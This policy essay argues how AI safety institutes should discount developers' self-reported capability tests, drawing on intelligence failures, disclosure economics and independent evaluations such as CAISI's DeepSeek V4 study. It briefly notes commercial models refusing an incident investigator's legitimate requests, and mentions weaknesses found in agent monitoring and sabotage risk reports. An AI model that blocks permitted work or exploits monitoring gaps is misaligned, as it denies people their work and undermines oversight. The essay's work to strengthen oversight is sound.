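In the bottom row, the developer is equally likely to say "below" whether or not it's true, so its report provides no evidence, and adding more testers with the same habit doesn't help. By contrast, lowering the 0.95 to 0.80 would raise the 9.5% only to 11%. An analyst should therefore spend much more time finding out how often the developer's tests would miss a dangerous ability than how often they would raise a false alarm.

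### A hundred reports from one man

The same reasoning explains why Curveball's 95 reports should have counted for little more than his first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst in 2000 thought Iraq was as likely as not to have mobile laboratories, and that an Iraqi engineer was twice as likely to come forward with this story if they existed as if they didn't. After the first report, the odds would be 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

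An honest witness and a man who had invented the story to get asylum would both go on answering interviewers' questions. The next report was about equally likely whether or not he was honest, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it barely changed the odds. An analyst who treated each of a hundred reports as new evidence, and doubled the odds every time, would have reached odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

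The later reports had a little value, because a liar is more likely to be caught in a contradiction. If an honest man had a 90% chance of getting through the other 99 reports without a serious contradiction, and a liar had a 75% chance, a clean record would raise the odds that Curveball was honest to 2.4 to 1 at best, or 71%. His record wasn't clean, since satellite images showed a wall where he said the trailers drove.

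Something similar can happen with a system card that lists a hundred test scores. If the testers ran every test on the same snapshot of the model with the same poorly chosen software, one fault could have lowered all the scores. More questions will help if a test would miss the danger because of bad luck with a few questions, but if the method is at fault, the analyst in the earlier example would still estimate 9.5% after the hundredth test.

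Agreement between sources is also stronger evidence for some claims than for others. In *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker imagines a man who is asked for a seven-digit code he can't remember, and guesses. If a second person who has had no contact with him guesses the same number, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, even though neither was confident. On a yes-or-no question, two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

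Whether a model is below the threshold is a yes-or-no question, and testers who are careless or eager to please will tend to say that it is. Agreement between testers on this point is therefore weak evidence. If two testers separately found that a model made the same odd mistake at the same step of a simulated attack, that would be much stronger evidence that both had seen something real.

Tucker adds that detail in a single-source story should make an analyst more doubtful, because a specific claim is less likely to be true at the outset than a vague one. Some kind of Iraqi weapons programme was much more probable than mobile laboratories, but the agencies treated the detail as a point in Curveball's favour. Tucker goes too far in arguing that confidence in a single source's claim can never exceed the source's reliability, since an analyst may already have had good reasons to believe the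 claim. In that case, most of the confidence comes from those reasons, and the analyst ought to say so.

### Which way the source leans

In the example, the developer reports a dangerous model as above the threshold 60% of the time and a safe model as above it only 5% of the time. A report of "above" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12, and it raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 75%. A reassurance from the same company lowered it only to 9.5%. Investigators have long given extra weight to admissions against interest, and this calculation supports the practice, provided the admission really is against the company's interest.

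It isn't always easy to tell which way a developer's interests bias its disclosures. A developer may lose sales or face new rules if its model looks dangerous, but it may also want investors, customers and defence ministries to believe that the model is extraordinarily powerful. A model that can find flaws in any network is a hazard, but also a product that security companies would pay for. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. This was an admission with consequences under its safety policy, but also a claim, in a document meant to sell shares, that its technology was improving very fast.

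The next table compares the developer from the example, which tends to hide bad news, with an invented one that tends to boast. In both cases, the starting estimate is a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold.

| Developer | Says "above" when the model is above | Says "above" when it is below | Chance of danger after "above" | Chance of danger after "below" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to hide | 60% | 5% | 75% | 9.5% |
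| Tends to boast | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3.4% |

If a developer likes to boast about its models, an analyst should give less weight to its warnings that a model is dangerously capable and more weight to its assurances that a model is not, because those assurances go against its interest. The analyst should work out which way the developer's interest runs for each claim, because the same firm may play up its model's coding ability and play down how easily users can get past the safeguards.

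One useful test is whether the company acted on its claim at its own expense. When Anthropic found that results from its planning trial were close to its limit, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which presumably cost money and annoyed some customers. A warning that brings a company only publicity deserves more suspicion. A claim is also more credible if the company makes it to both its regulator and its investors, rather than only to whichever group wants to hear it.

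An assessment that mentions in a footnote that the developer ran the tests, but uses the developer's figure unchanged, has not discounted for the conflict of interest. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers and certifiers report quality, describes work by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggesting that people don't discount advice from biased advisers as much as they should. Disclosing the bias may even make advisers feel free to exaggerate more.

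### What silence implies

Developers also leave things out, and economists have a result about how to interpret omissions. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling apples in closed boxes that can hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say as little as he likes, but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there are exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, he may as well tell them the exact number.

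In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved much the same thing for a salesman and a buyer, and suggested that such models could also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. The buyer treats anything the salesman withholds as very unfavourable, a response Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Applied to AI, the rule gives an analyst a good first guess. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Grossman's buyer would have read that as "just under 2", and the company's private central estimate was just below two.

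The result depends on conditions that AI developers often don't meet. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind it, several of them strong, and point out that in many real markets sellers withhold information and buyers don't assume the worst. Four of the unmet conditions matter most here.

**Developers may withhold even excellent results.** Publishing the details of a test on nerve agents might help someone make them, and describing a training method might help a rival. Suppose that developers would withhold 90% of bad results and only 5% of good ones. Silence would then raise the probability of a bad result from 20% to 82%. If security and trade secrecy led them to withhold half of the good results instead of 5%, silence would raise it only to 31%.

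**The developer may not know.** It may never have run the relevant test. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that a duty to disclose can discourage sellers from finding out about their products, so a drug company that had to publish every finding might do fewer studies of side effects. Analysts give developers the same incentive if they treat a refusal to disclose as damning but a missing test as neutral. A missing test should count against the claim that a model is safe, though less heavily than a hidden result.

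**Readers can discount for withheld results only if they can tell that something is missing.** In Milgrom's model the buyer can detect any withholding. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and finds that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. Suppose that a developer commissions three independent tests, each with the error rates from the earlier example, and publishes only one, which came out "below". If the model is above the threshold, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the three tests will come out "below" (1 − 0.6³). If the model is below it, this is almost certain. The published result therefore lowers the chance that the model is above the threshold only from 20% to 16%. The same result would lower it to 9.5% if the developer had run only one test. An analyst needs to know how many tests the company ran before deciding how much weight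 to give the published one.

Readers can be too trusting when a source leaves something out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players with favourable information disclosed it, and those with unfavourable information tended to withhold it. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Government analysts rarely get such feedback, because they may never learn what a company left out.

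Silence across a whole industry is even harder to interpret. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful, because the subject would have put people off smoking altogether. An AI developer with better safeguards than its rivals might avoid the comparison for the same reason.

A developer's silence is weaker evidence of a bad result when its own government asked for it, as the White House did when it wanted models kept from Britain's institute. It is stronger evidence when the developer also refuses to let officials read the material in confidence, because the need for secrecy then explains much less of the silence. The chance of a bad result then moves back towards 82%.

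Evaluators can also write contracts that make silence easier to interpret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a clause under which a developer could block an evaluator's findings but would still have to disclose the evaluation's purpose and dates. Readers would then know that findings existed, as Milgrom's result requires, whereas a silent withdrawal would leave them unaware.

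### Letters and numbers

Intelligence services discount doubtful sources using the Admiralty Code, a grading system that dates from the 1940s and that NATO countries use in some form. An officer grades a source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge it. The officer separately grades the information's credibility from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge it. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2.

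Keeping the two grades separate is a good idea because a trustworthy source can pass on a mistake and a known liar can tell the truth. For an AI claim, the letter would grade the developer's record and the number would grade how well the claim fits the other evidence.

In practice officers don't keep ratings of reliability and accuracy separate. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, reports that in an earlier US Army field exercise 87% of the rated reports had matching grades such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. He then tested 37 army captains who were finishing a course for intelligence officers. Only ten treated the two scales as independent, as their field manual instructed.

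Samet also asked the captains how likely a report was to be true, given only one of its grades. Their answers ran from 15% to 70% for a source graded "not usually reliable" and from 65% to 99% for one graded "completely reliable". The captains seem to have understood the scale, since they mostly agreed on the order of the grades and each was fairly consistent over two weeks. But a colleague who saw only a captain's grade could not have known what probability that captain attached to it.

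More recent experiments found similar problems. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), a team of psychologists, asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to judge information with various pairs of grades. On average, the analysts thought that improbable information from a completely reliable source (A5) was more trustworthy than confirmed information from an unreliable source (E1), but that the E1 information was more likely to be accurate. How analysts rank two reports can therefore depend on whether they are asked about trustworthiness or accuracy.

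Tucker identifies a more basic weakness in the code. It gives two grades but no rule for combining them, so an analyst can't use it to decide how far to revise a judgment. Circular reporting can also improve a claim's grade, because a claim that comes back through another channel can go up to a 1.

A single letter grade for reliability suits AI developers particularly badly. A company may report coding scores accurately for years because thousands of customers can check them, but that record is a poor guide to how it would report a one-off finding that nobody can check. Tucker warns that an adversary can exploit such a record by feeding an agency many true but trivial facts before one important lie. The grade can mislead even if a developer intends no such deception.

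Samet proposed replacing both grades with a single number, the probability that the report is true. It would be better to ask for two numbers, how likely this source would be to make the claim if it were true and how likely if it were false. Samet's number already includes the officer's prior opinion of the claim, so an analyst who then adds their own opinion counts much the same thing twice.

### The objection to invented numbers

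Many analysts dislike this kind of arithmetic because the 0.40 probability that a developer would report "below" is a guess, and a result of 9.5% makes that guess look more precise than it is. Zlotnick reports that his CIA colleagues made the same complaint and also said that people trained to work with words find it very hard to express belief as an exact figure.

He answered that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but can't see the disagreement. Samet's results with captains support this. He also pointed to research suggesting that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining them, so it makes some sense to let a formula do the combining.

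Tucker replies that precision often doesn't matter. When several independent sources agree on something detailed, coincidence is so unlikely that an analyst could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still reach the same conclusion. That's true of seven-digit codes, but it doesn't help much with a developer's reassurance, because the two probabilities may be as close as 0.40 and 0.95 and the conclusion then depends on the guess.

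The best argument for using numbers in such cases is that they show which disagreements matter. Suppose two analysts put the chance of a false reassurance at 0.20 and 0.70, which makes the chance of danger 5% or 15.6%. If the government would require extra safeguards at either figure, the analysts don't need to settle their disagreement. If it would require them only at the higher figure, the analysts need a better estimate of the chance of a false reassurance. They might ask the institute's testers to measure how often the developer's method misses an ability the testers have planted in a model.

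The critics are right that people can repeat a number without its assumptions. Someone will copy the 9.5% into a briefing, and later readers will take it for a measurement. Giving a range such as 5–16%, with the assumption behind each end, makes this less likely. No one has shown that the method works well on real developers' reports. There are too few known cases of a developer wrongly reporting a model as below a threshold to estimate an error rate. Zlotnick had a similar problem with surprise attacks, and claimed only that the early results justified more testing.

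### Discounting too much

Intelligence services have made mistakes by dismissing interested sources as well as by trusting them, as they did with Curveball. Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned that Egypt was planning to attack in 1973. In 1962 Cuban refugees correctly reported what looked like medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick suggests that analysts who doubted the refugees may have done so because they couldn't believe the Soviet Union would be foolish enough to send such missiles.

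In the Cuban case the analysts would have used their prior opinion twice. They started out thinking missiles unlikely, which was reasonable, and then trusted the witnesses less for reporting them. If the developer in the example reports "above", the analyst should raise the chance of danger from 20% to 75%. If the analyst instead cuts the report's ratio from 12 to 2 because it is hard to believe, the chance reaches only 33%, even though the analyst has learned nothing new against the source.

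This could easily happen with AI. An official who thinks talk of dangerous models is mostly marketing will be inclined to call every warning hype, while one who thinks the companies are reckless will be inclined to call every reassurance spin. Either can cite the developer's interest, because developers can benefit both from exaggerating the danger and from playing it down.

Disbelieving everything a developer says is also less cautious than it seems, because it assumes the developer would say the same things whatever its tests showed. Few developers are that unreliable. An analyst who heavily discounts a company's reassurances because it tends to play down problems also has to take its warnings seriously, since such a company rarely warns without cause.

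A simple safeguard is for the analyst to write down both probabilities before opening the developer's report and seeing its answer. Any later change should have a reason unrelated to that answer, such as learning that the testers had only two days.

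## Stating the reliance on developers and correcting the record

An analyst who has decided how far to trust a developer's claim must also explain that decision to readers who haven't seen the evidence. The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq failed to explain how far its sources could be trusted, and US intelligence agencies now have written rules about such explanations.

### What US analysts must now disclose

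In 2004 Congress ordered checks on whether intelligence reports express their uncertainties properly. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued two directives, which it later replaced with fuller versions. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers reasoning and uncertainty, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. According to FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*, the original Directive 206 was meant to help readers understand the quantity and quality of the information behind an analysis, and readers of the 2002 estimate had been misled about both.

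| What went wrong over Iraq | What analysts should now do | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate credited "multiple sensitive sources" with what was mainly one man's story | Cite the most original usable source and identify who produced it (206) | ODNI only "strongly" encourages a summary of which sources really corroborate each other |
| "Deemed credible" meant only that the story was technically plausible | Describe factors such as a source's access, validation, motives and possible bias (206) | Analysts take the description from the collector's own report |
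| Nobody explained what "high confidence" meant | Explain the grounds for confidence (203) | ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low |
| Analysts based their chemical weapons judgement partly on the biological one | State the assumptions an argument depends on, and what follows if they are wrong (203) | Analysts have to notice that they are assuming something |
| Analysts explained away contrary evidence | Assess other explanations and say what evidence would change the judgement (203) | An analyst can list a rival explanation and dismiss it in a line |
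| A known fabricator's report stayed in circulation | Give each source an identifier, so that readers can find it (206) | Neither directive makes anyone warn the people who relied on a withdrawn report |

An analyst could follow the compulsory parts of Directive 206 and still mislead readers about Curveball. The analyst could have cited his 95 reports in 95 endnotes, each correctly naming the Defense Intelligence Agency as publisher. The descriptions of him would have repeated whatever his handlers chose to write. A busy reader would have needed the optional summary to learn that all 95 reports came from one man.

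The directives bind only intelligence agencies, so they don't apply to CAISI or AISI. An AI safety institute could adopt most of them unchanged, except the rule that agencies remove sourcing from versions they release to the public. Outside experts, who are often best placed to notice that two AI evaluations share an origin, usually see only the public version.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable something is, and confidence is how well supported that judgment is. Under Directive 203, analysts express likelihood in fixed terms, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "very unlikely" (5–20%) and "likely" (55–80%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers used to confuse the two.

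Researchers at the National Intelligence University found in a 2024 paper that agencies disagreed about what the confidence levels meant and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. They also pointed out that likelihood and confidence can't be fully separated, since weak evidence affects both. For example, an analyst can sensibly write with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but it makes no sense to write with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade.

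Assessors of AI risk are prone to the second kind of mistake. "The risk is negligible, although we had little time to test" is a near-certain judgement with weak grounds. The judgement can be reasonable if the assessor has other reasons to think the risk is small, but the assessor should then give them, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report.

In the earlier example, a developer reported that its model was below a danger threshold, and the chance that the model was above it was still between 5% and 16%. In the directive's terms, the analyst could write: "It is very unlikely that the model is above the threshold. Confidence in this judgement is low because the judgement depends on the developer's own tests, and nobody has measured how often those tests miss a dangerous ability."

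The scale needs one change for AI, which is to give the probability of very harmful outcomes as a number. Its lowest band is 1–5%, so an analyst could otherwise describe a 4% chance of a catastrophe as "almost no chance".

### Redaction statements

METR opens many of its reports with a short statement about what a company removed. The wording varies, and readers can learn more from some versions than from others. The table compares three of these statements with a sentence from the British government. On 3 December 2026, a Foreign Office minister told an MP in a written answer, published as *USA*, that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, 2026).

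| Statement | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November study: Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a table lists what METR could and couldn't discuss | How much is missing, and roughly what kind of evidence it was | That the missing evidence supports the conclusion |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report: the review describes every redaction important to its conclusions | Which conclusions depend on hidden evidence | METR's view of what was important |
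| METR's report on four developers: apart from what it notes, nothing else redacted was important to its conclusions | Whether a particular conclusion carries such a note | METR's view of what was important, for four companies at once |
| The minister's answer in UK Parliament's record | Almost nothing, since it names no model, date or terms of access | Which models AISI tested, and what it found |

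The minister was answering a question about talks with Washington, so a detailed account of methods wasn't to be expected. But officials repeat statements like this one, and it is easy to misread. A reader can't tell whether AISI has since tested Mythos 5.1, the model it missed in September, or whether the minister meant most capable models or all of them.

AISI's own account of GPT-5.5 was much more informative than the minister's and included what AISI had been unable to verify. Most of the useful detail disappeared between the testers and the minister, much as doubts about Curveball did on their way up the CIA. CAISI had stopped publishing evaluations by August, so readers have none to compare with its recent findings.

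A redaction statement covers only what a company removed from a finished report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed in its November study that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion that could be redacted. METR also reported that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. An assessor should ask for both kinds of disclosure, especially a list of the questions an evaluator planned to answer but didn't.

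### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a September essay giving Ajeya Cotra's personal view rather than METR's, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra reasons that there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, so an evaluator adds little by "verifying" them. Cotra would have evaluators investigate as scientists do and show their evidence. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on hard questions.

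Cotra expects this to let companies copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because sharing details privately with a rival is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from going faster, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones, so companies would find it harder to hire a friendly one. Cotra admits that no evaluator can publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

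The arguments against full publication concern trade secrets, misuse and evaluators' access. Anthropic cites the first two as its reasons for letting evaluators read material it won't publish. On access, Bot Mutiny reports that METR has admitted its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the steps for making a nerve agent, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of hours testers spent or the version of the model they used.

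Anthropic justified the redactions in METR's November study by citing trade secrets, and that argument is harder to dismiss. The first gain that Cotra describes depends on competitors reading one another's methods, and information that helps them monitor AI agents better may also help them train models faster.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, also asked Anthropic in November for METR's unredacted study. The company refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Pip White, its head for the UK and Ireland. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that commercial sensitivity did not prevent the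 company from showing the report to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument in this exchange. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a document shared with MPs and their staff would leak, but White didn't raise that concern, and a supervised reading room would reduce the risk.

Losing access is the most serious worry in practice, since developers might show nothing to an evaluator who insisted on publishing everything. The public learned far more from METR's redacted study than it would have from no study. A workable compromise is for evaluators to publish their evidence by default, and for a second reader with no stake in the company to see whatever they leave out and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. That would provide a check on the evaluator, but it would do little for outside scientists or for companies that want to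 learn from their rivals' safety work, so it is a fallback.

### One paragraph written twice

Here is how a hurried official might summarise the evidence on research speed:

Multiple evaluations indicate that AI is substantially accelerating research at leading developers. Independent assessors and industry agree that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, and confidence in this trend is high.

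Here is the same finding with its reliance on the developer stated:

Anthropic is very likely improving its models on well-specified tasks faster than it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's best estimate is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Confidence in the size of the increase is low because all the evidence traces back to Anthropic's internal records. METR analysed those records between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and interviewed staff about 15 times, but did not run the unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and we have not read the full version. The estimate would fall if an outside rerun of Anthropic's tests produced lower scores for its newest models or higher scores for its older ones. METR studied only Anthropic, so the figure should not be applied to other companies.

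In the first version, "leading developers" means Anthropic. The "multiple evaluations" are METR's study and its review of the August risk report, both published on the same day and based on the same private data. The only agreement from "industry" is White's letter, and Anthropic's agreement with an analysis of its own records is not independent confirmation.

The second version is much longer, and a minister may read only the first two sentences. An official who shortens it should therefore keep "one independent origin" and drop the dates and the number of interviews. If the authors later read the unredacted study, they should say so and reconsider their confidence level, which could rise or fall.

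### Correcting the record

Even a carefully worded paragraph becomes wrong when its source changes. METR's reviews are a good model for marking such changes. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differ. Anyone who cited the earlier review can find out what changed, but only if they check again.

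The intelligence directives have the same gap. Under Directive 203, analysts explain how a new judgement differs from an older one, and under Directive 206 they keep copies of what they issued. But in most cases they need to keep a record of a web page or phone call for only a year, whereas Curveball's first reports circulated for about four years before the agencies recalled them.

A register could close the gap by linking each claim to its source in both directions. ODNI already has a technical specification for machine-readable citations, partly so that intelligence collectors can see how often analysts use their data. The same links could carry warnings. A register for AI assessments would work like this:

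1. The analyst gives each claim a number and links it to a saved copy of the exact version of the source, with its date.
2. The analyst also links it to any other claim that depends on it, so that a fault in one judgement reaches the judgements built on top.
3. The institute records everyone who received the assessment and every later document that cites it.
4. When a company withdraws or revises a report, a named official marks the affected claims as under review within two working days, without waiting for the analysis.
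5. The analyst decides whether each claim stands, becomes weaker or falls, and writes down why.
6. The official sends every recipient the old sentence, the new one and the reason, and chases anyone who doesn't confirm receipt.

Three entries, drawn from events in 2026, show the kinds of notice it would produce.

| Claim | Source | What the notice should say |
|---|---|---|
| No surveyed employee thought Claude Opus 4.6 met Anthropic's threshold | Anthropic's February risk report, original version | Corrected. One of the 16 never directly answered the question |
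| The risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | The same report, and METR's review of it | Still stands, but because of METR's tests and the model's public record. Don't cite the survey as support |
| OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses affecting production that METR and Redwood Research found in its agent monitoring | OpenAI's statement, relayed by Bot Mutiny | Unconfirmed. METR has not verified the fixes |

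Developers could agree to tell the institute whenever they revise a report. Until they do, somebody has to compare the published files with the saved copies, perhaps once a month. The main danger is that people will learn to ignore the notices if too many are trivial, so the register should log every change but send a notice only when the wording of a claim or the confidence in it changes.

The institute can test the register by entering a fictitious withdrawal and timing how long the notice takes to reach the last recipient. It can also search new briefings for claims it has already withdrawn. If companies have revised several reports in six months and the institute has issued no notices through the register, the most likely explanation is that nobody is using it.

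### Getting dissent to decision-makers

A register corrects errors that somebody has admitted, so analysts also need a way to object when they think a claim is wrong and their managers disagree. Under Directive 203, each agency names someone to handle analysts' concerns. An analyst who has exhausted the agency's procedures, or doubts that those procedures will stay confidential, can go to an ombuds at ODNI who holds no other post there and can start an inquiry. Agencies should also tell their readers about significant differences of judgement.

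An ombuds would have given the CIA analysts who questioned Curveball somewhere to take their concerns. But an ombuds deals with faults in analysis, often over weeks, and doesn't take objections to a minister who must decide within days. An ombuds also wouldn't have stopped someone else from softening Margaret Henoch's objections in a written summary.

An AI safety institute could handle dissent from its assessments with a few rules. The dissenter writes an objection of no more than a page, and nobody else may edit it except to remove secrets. The objection stays attached to the assessment, and the official making the decision signs to confirm having read it. The people who wrote the assessment reply in writing. If the dispute concerns a source, someone who didn't write the assessment decides it. In a small institute, where everyone knows who objected, any ombuds should work for another department.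 Informal briefings, such as those CAISI staff reportedly gave a White House office, are a particular risk because they leave no record of whether anyone mentioned the doubts.

This route can also fail without anyone noticing. A year without any dissent is a bad sign for a team working on questions this uncertain, and so is a pattern of dissenters moving to other jobs. The most direct check is to ask ministers, a week after a briefing, what the strongest objection to it was, and compare their answers with what the dissenter wrote.

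## Collecting evidence without the developer's permission

An AI safety institute can depend on developers for almost everything it knows, even if it is open about this. International nuclear inspectors had a similar problem before 1991. They checked what governments declared and missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Each country declares its material and sites, and until the 1990s inspectors concentrated on confirming those declarations. Iraq built a second, undeclared set of facilities alongside the declared ones. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Iraq outwardly complied in full with its obligations.

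Inspectors found the hidden programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council asked the IAEA, in resolution 687, to verify that Iraq dismantled its nuclear weapons programme. Mayhew (2023) credits the inspections that followed with exposing the undeclared work. Outside information helped the inspectors choose sites, such as an army barracks that other governments had studied in overhead images. When Iraq obstructed them there, the IAEA's director general joined a mission to the country, and Iraq promised full access. In July it declared uranium enrichment work that it had hidden.

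According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, these events and later ones in North Korea helped the IAEA realise that it could not detect undeclared activity with the reports and access it had. The agency could make some improvements under its existing powers, but others needed a new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol, which it introduced in May 1997. Countries that adopt the protocol supply much more information, let inspectors into more places and allow them to take environmental samples at undeclared sites. Adoption is voluntary, as KAS's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes, and after more than twenty years Argentina, Brazil and Syria had not joined.

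Several conditions made the reform possible, and AI safety institutes lack most of them. Governments had seen a serious failure, the Security Council had given inspectors rights in a defeated country, and the new protocol could extend an existing treaty. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. But the IAEA used images from other governments before it had the protocol, and an institute can start gathering outside evidence about AI without a treaty.

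### Buying access like any other customer

An institute can pay to use a released model as any business does. The developer then has no say over when the institute runs its tests or how it words the results. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News draws a comparison with US road safety officials, who crash cars into walls and publish what happens to the dummies. AI testers could do much the same with released models, although a developer can close their account.

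Ordinary customers get the model with its safeguards on. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in and asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. A government tester with an ordinary account would get the same refusals.

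The AI Security Institute found that a fixed computing budget can also make tests systematically understate what AI agents can do. The budget is usually a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder, the institute compared the tokens agents used with the time a human expert would need, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own. Agents used thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. A small budget therefore cuts off the long tasks that matter most for judging danger.

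Extra computing improves scores most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. It didn't help on a set of medical questions, where every model reached its best score within the standard budget. Testers should therefore spend their money on hacking and software tests before medical ones.

### CAISI and the downloadable Chinese models

Testers have much more freedom with a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on rented chips, using the settings that DeepSeek, its Chinese developer, recommends. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of hard science questions. It then ran nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

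CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

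CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was close to models only two months old. The table, which gives the percentage of tasks solved, suggests where the difference comes from. Its last row is a simple average of the other six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
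|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Average of the other six | Software, science and mathematics | 92 | 87 | 88 |

DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks and slightly outscored it on average across the other six. DeepSeek had not reported results for any of the first three. CAISI built two of them, and PortBench and the puzzle set are not public, so their questions are unlikely to have leaked into DeepSeek's training data. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not see the results and then drop tests on which DeepSeek did well.

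That supports CAISI's reading, but there are other possibilities. CAISI chose the agent software for the hacking and programming tests, and its choice may suit some models better than others. Its scores on one public programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which it attributes to its set-up. The agent software can't explain the gap on the abstract puzzles, though. CAISI also limited agents to one million tokens on hacking and PortBench tasks, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. By the AI Security Institute's estimates, that is too few for many tasks that would take a person an hour. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's 32% hacking score from only some of the tasks.

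The agent software came from Inspect, a free testing toolkit that the British institute built. If both institutes had used it, their results would depend partly on the same software.

CAISI has interests of its own too. Its focus areas include encouraging the use of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST 2026). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which reported the centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, listed lagging adoption among the findings, alongside performance, cost and security. Adoption is a measure of market share rather than danger. An American agency might want to describe Chinese models as poor products, or as close rivals if it wanted tighter export controls, so an analyst can't simply assume that any bias in its findings runs in one direction.

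CAISI's second evaluation included a result that ran against CAISI's interest in promoting American AI, which makes the rest of the evaluation somewhat more believable. DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model most comparable on price, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 and rerun the public benchmarks, which is the better protection against CAISI's bias. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, whose questions are secret for a good reason. CAISI could reduce the problem by letting a foreign partner, or a university with no stake in the result, run the secret tests and publish its own scores.

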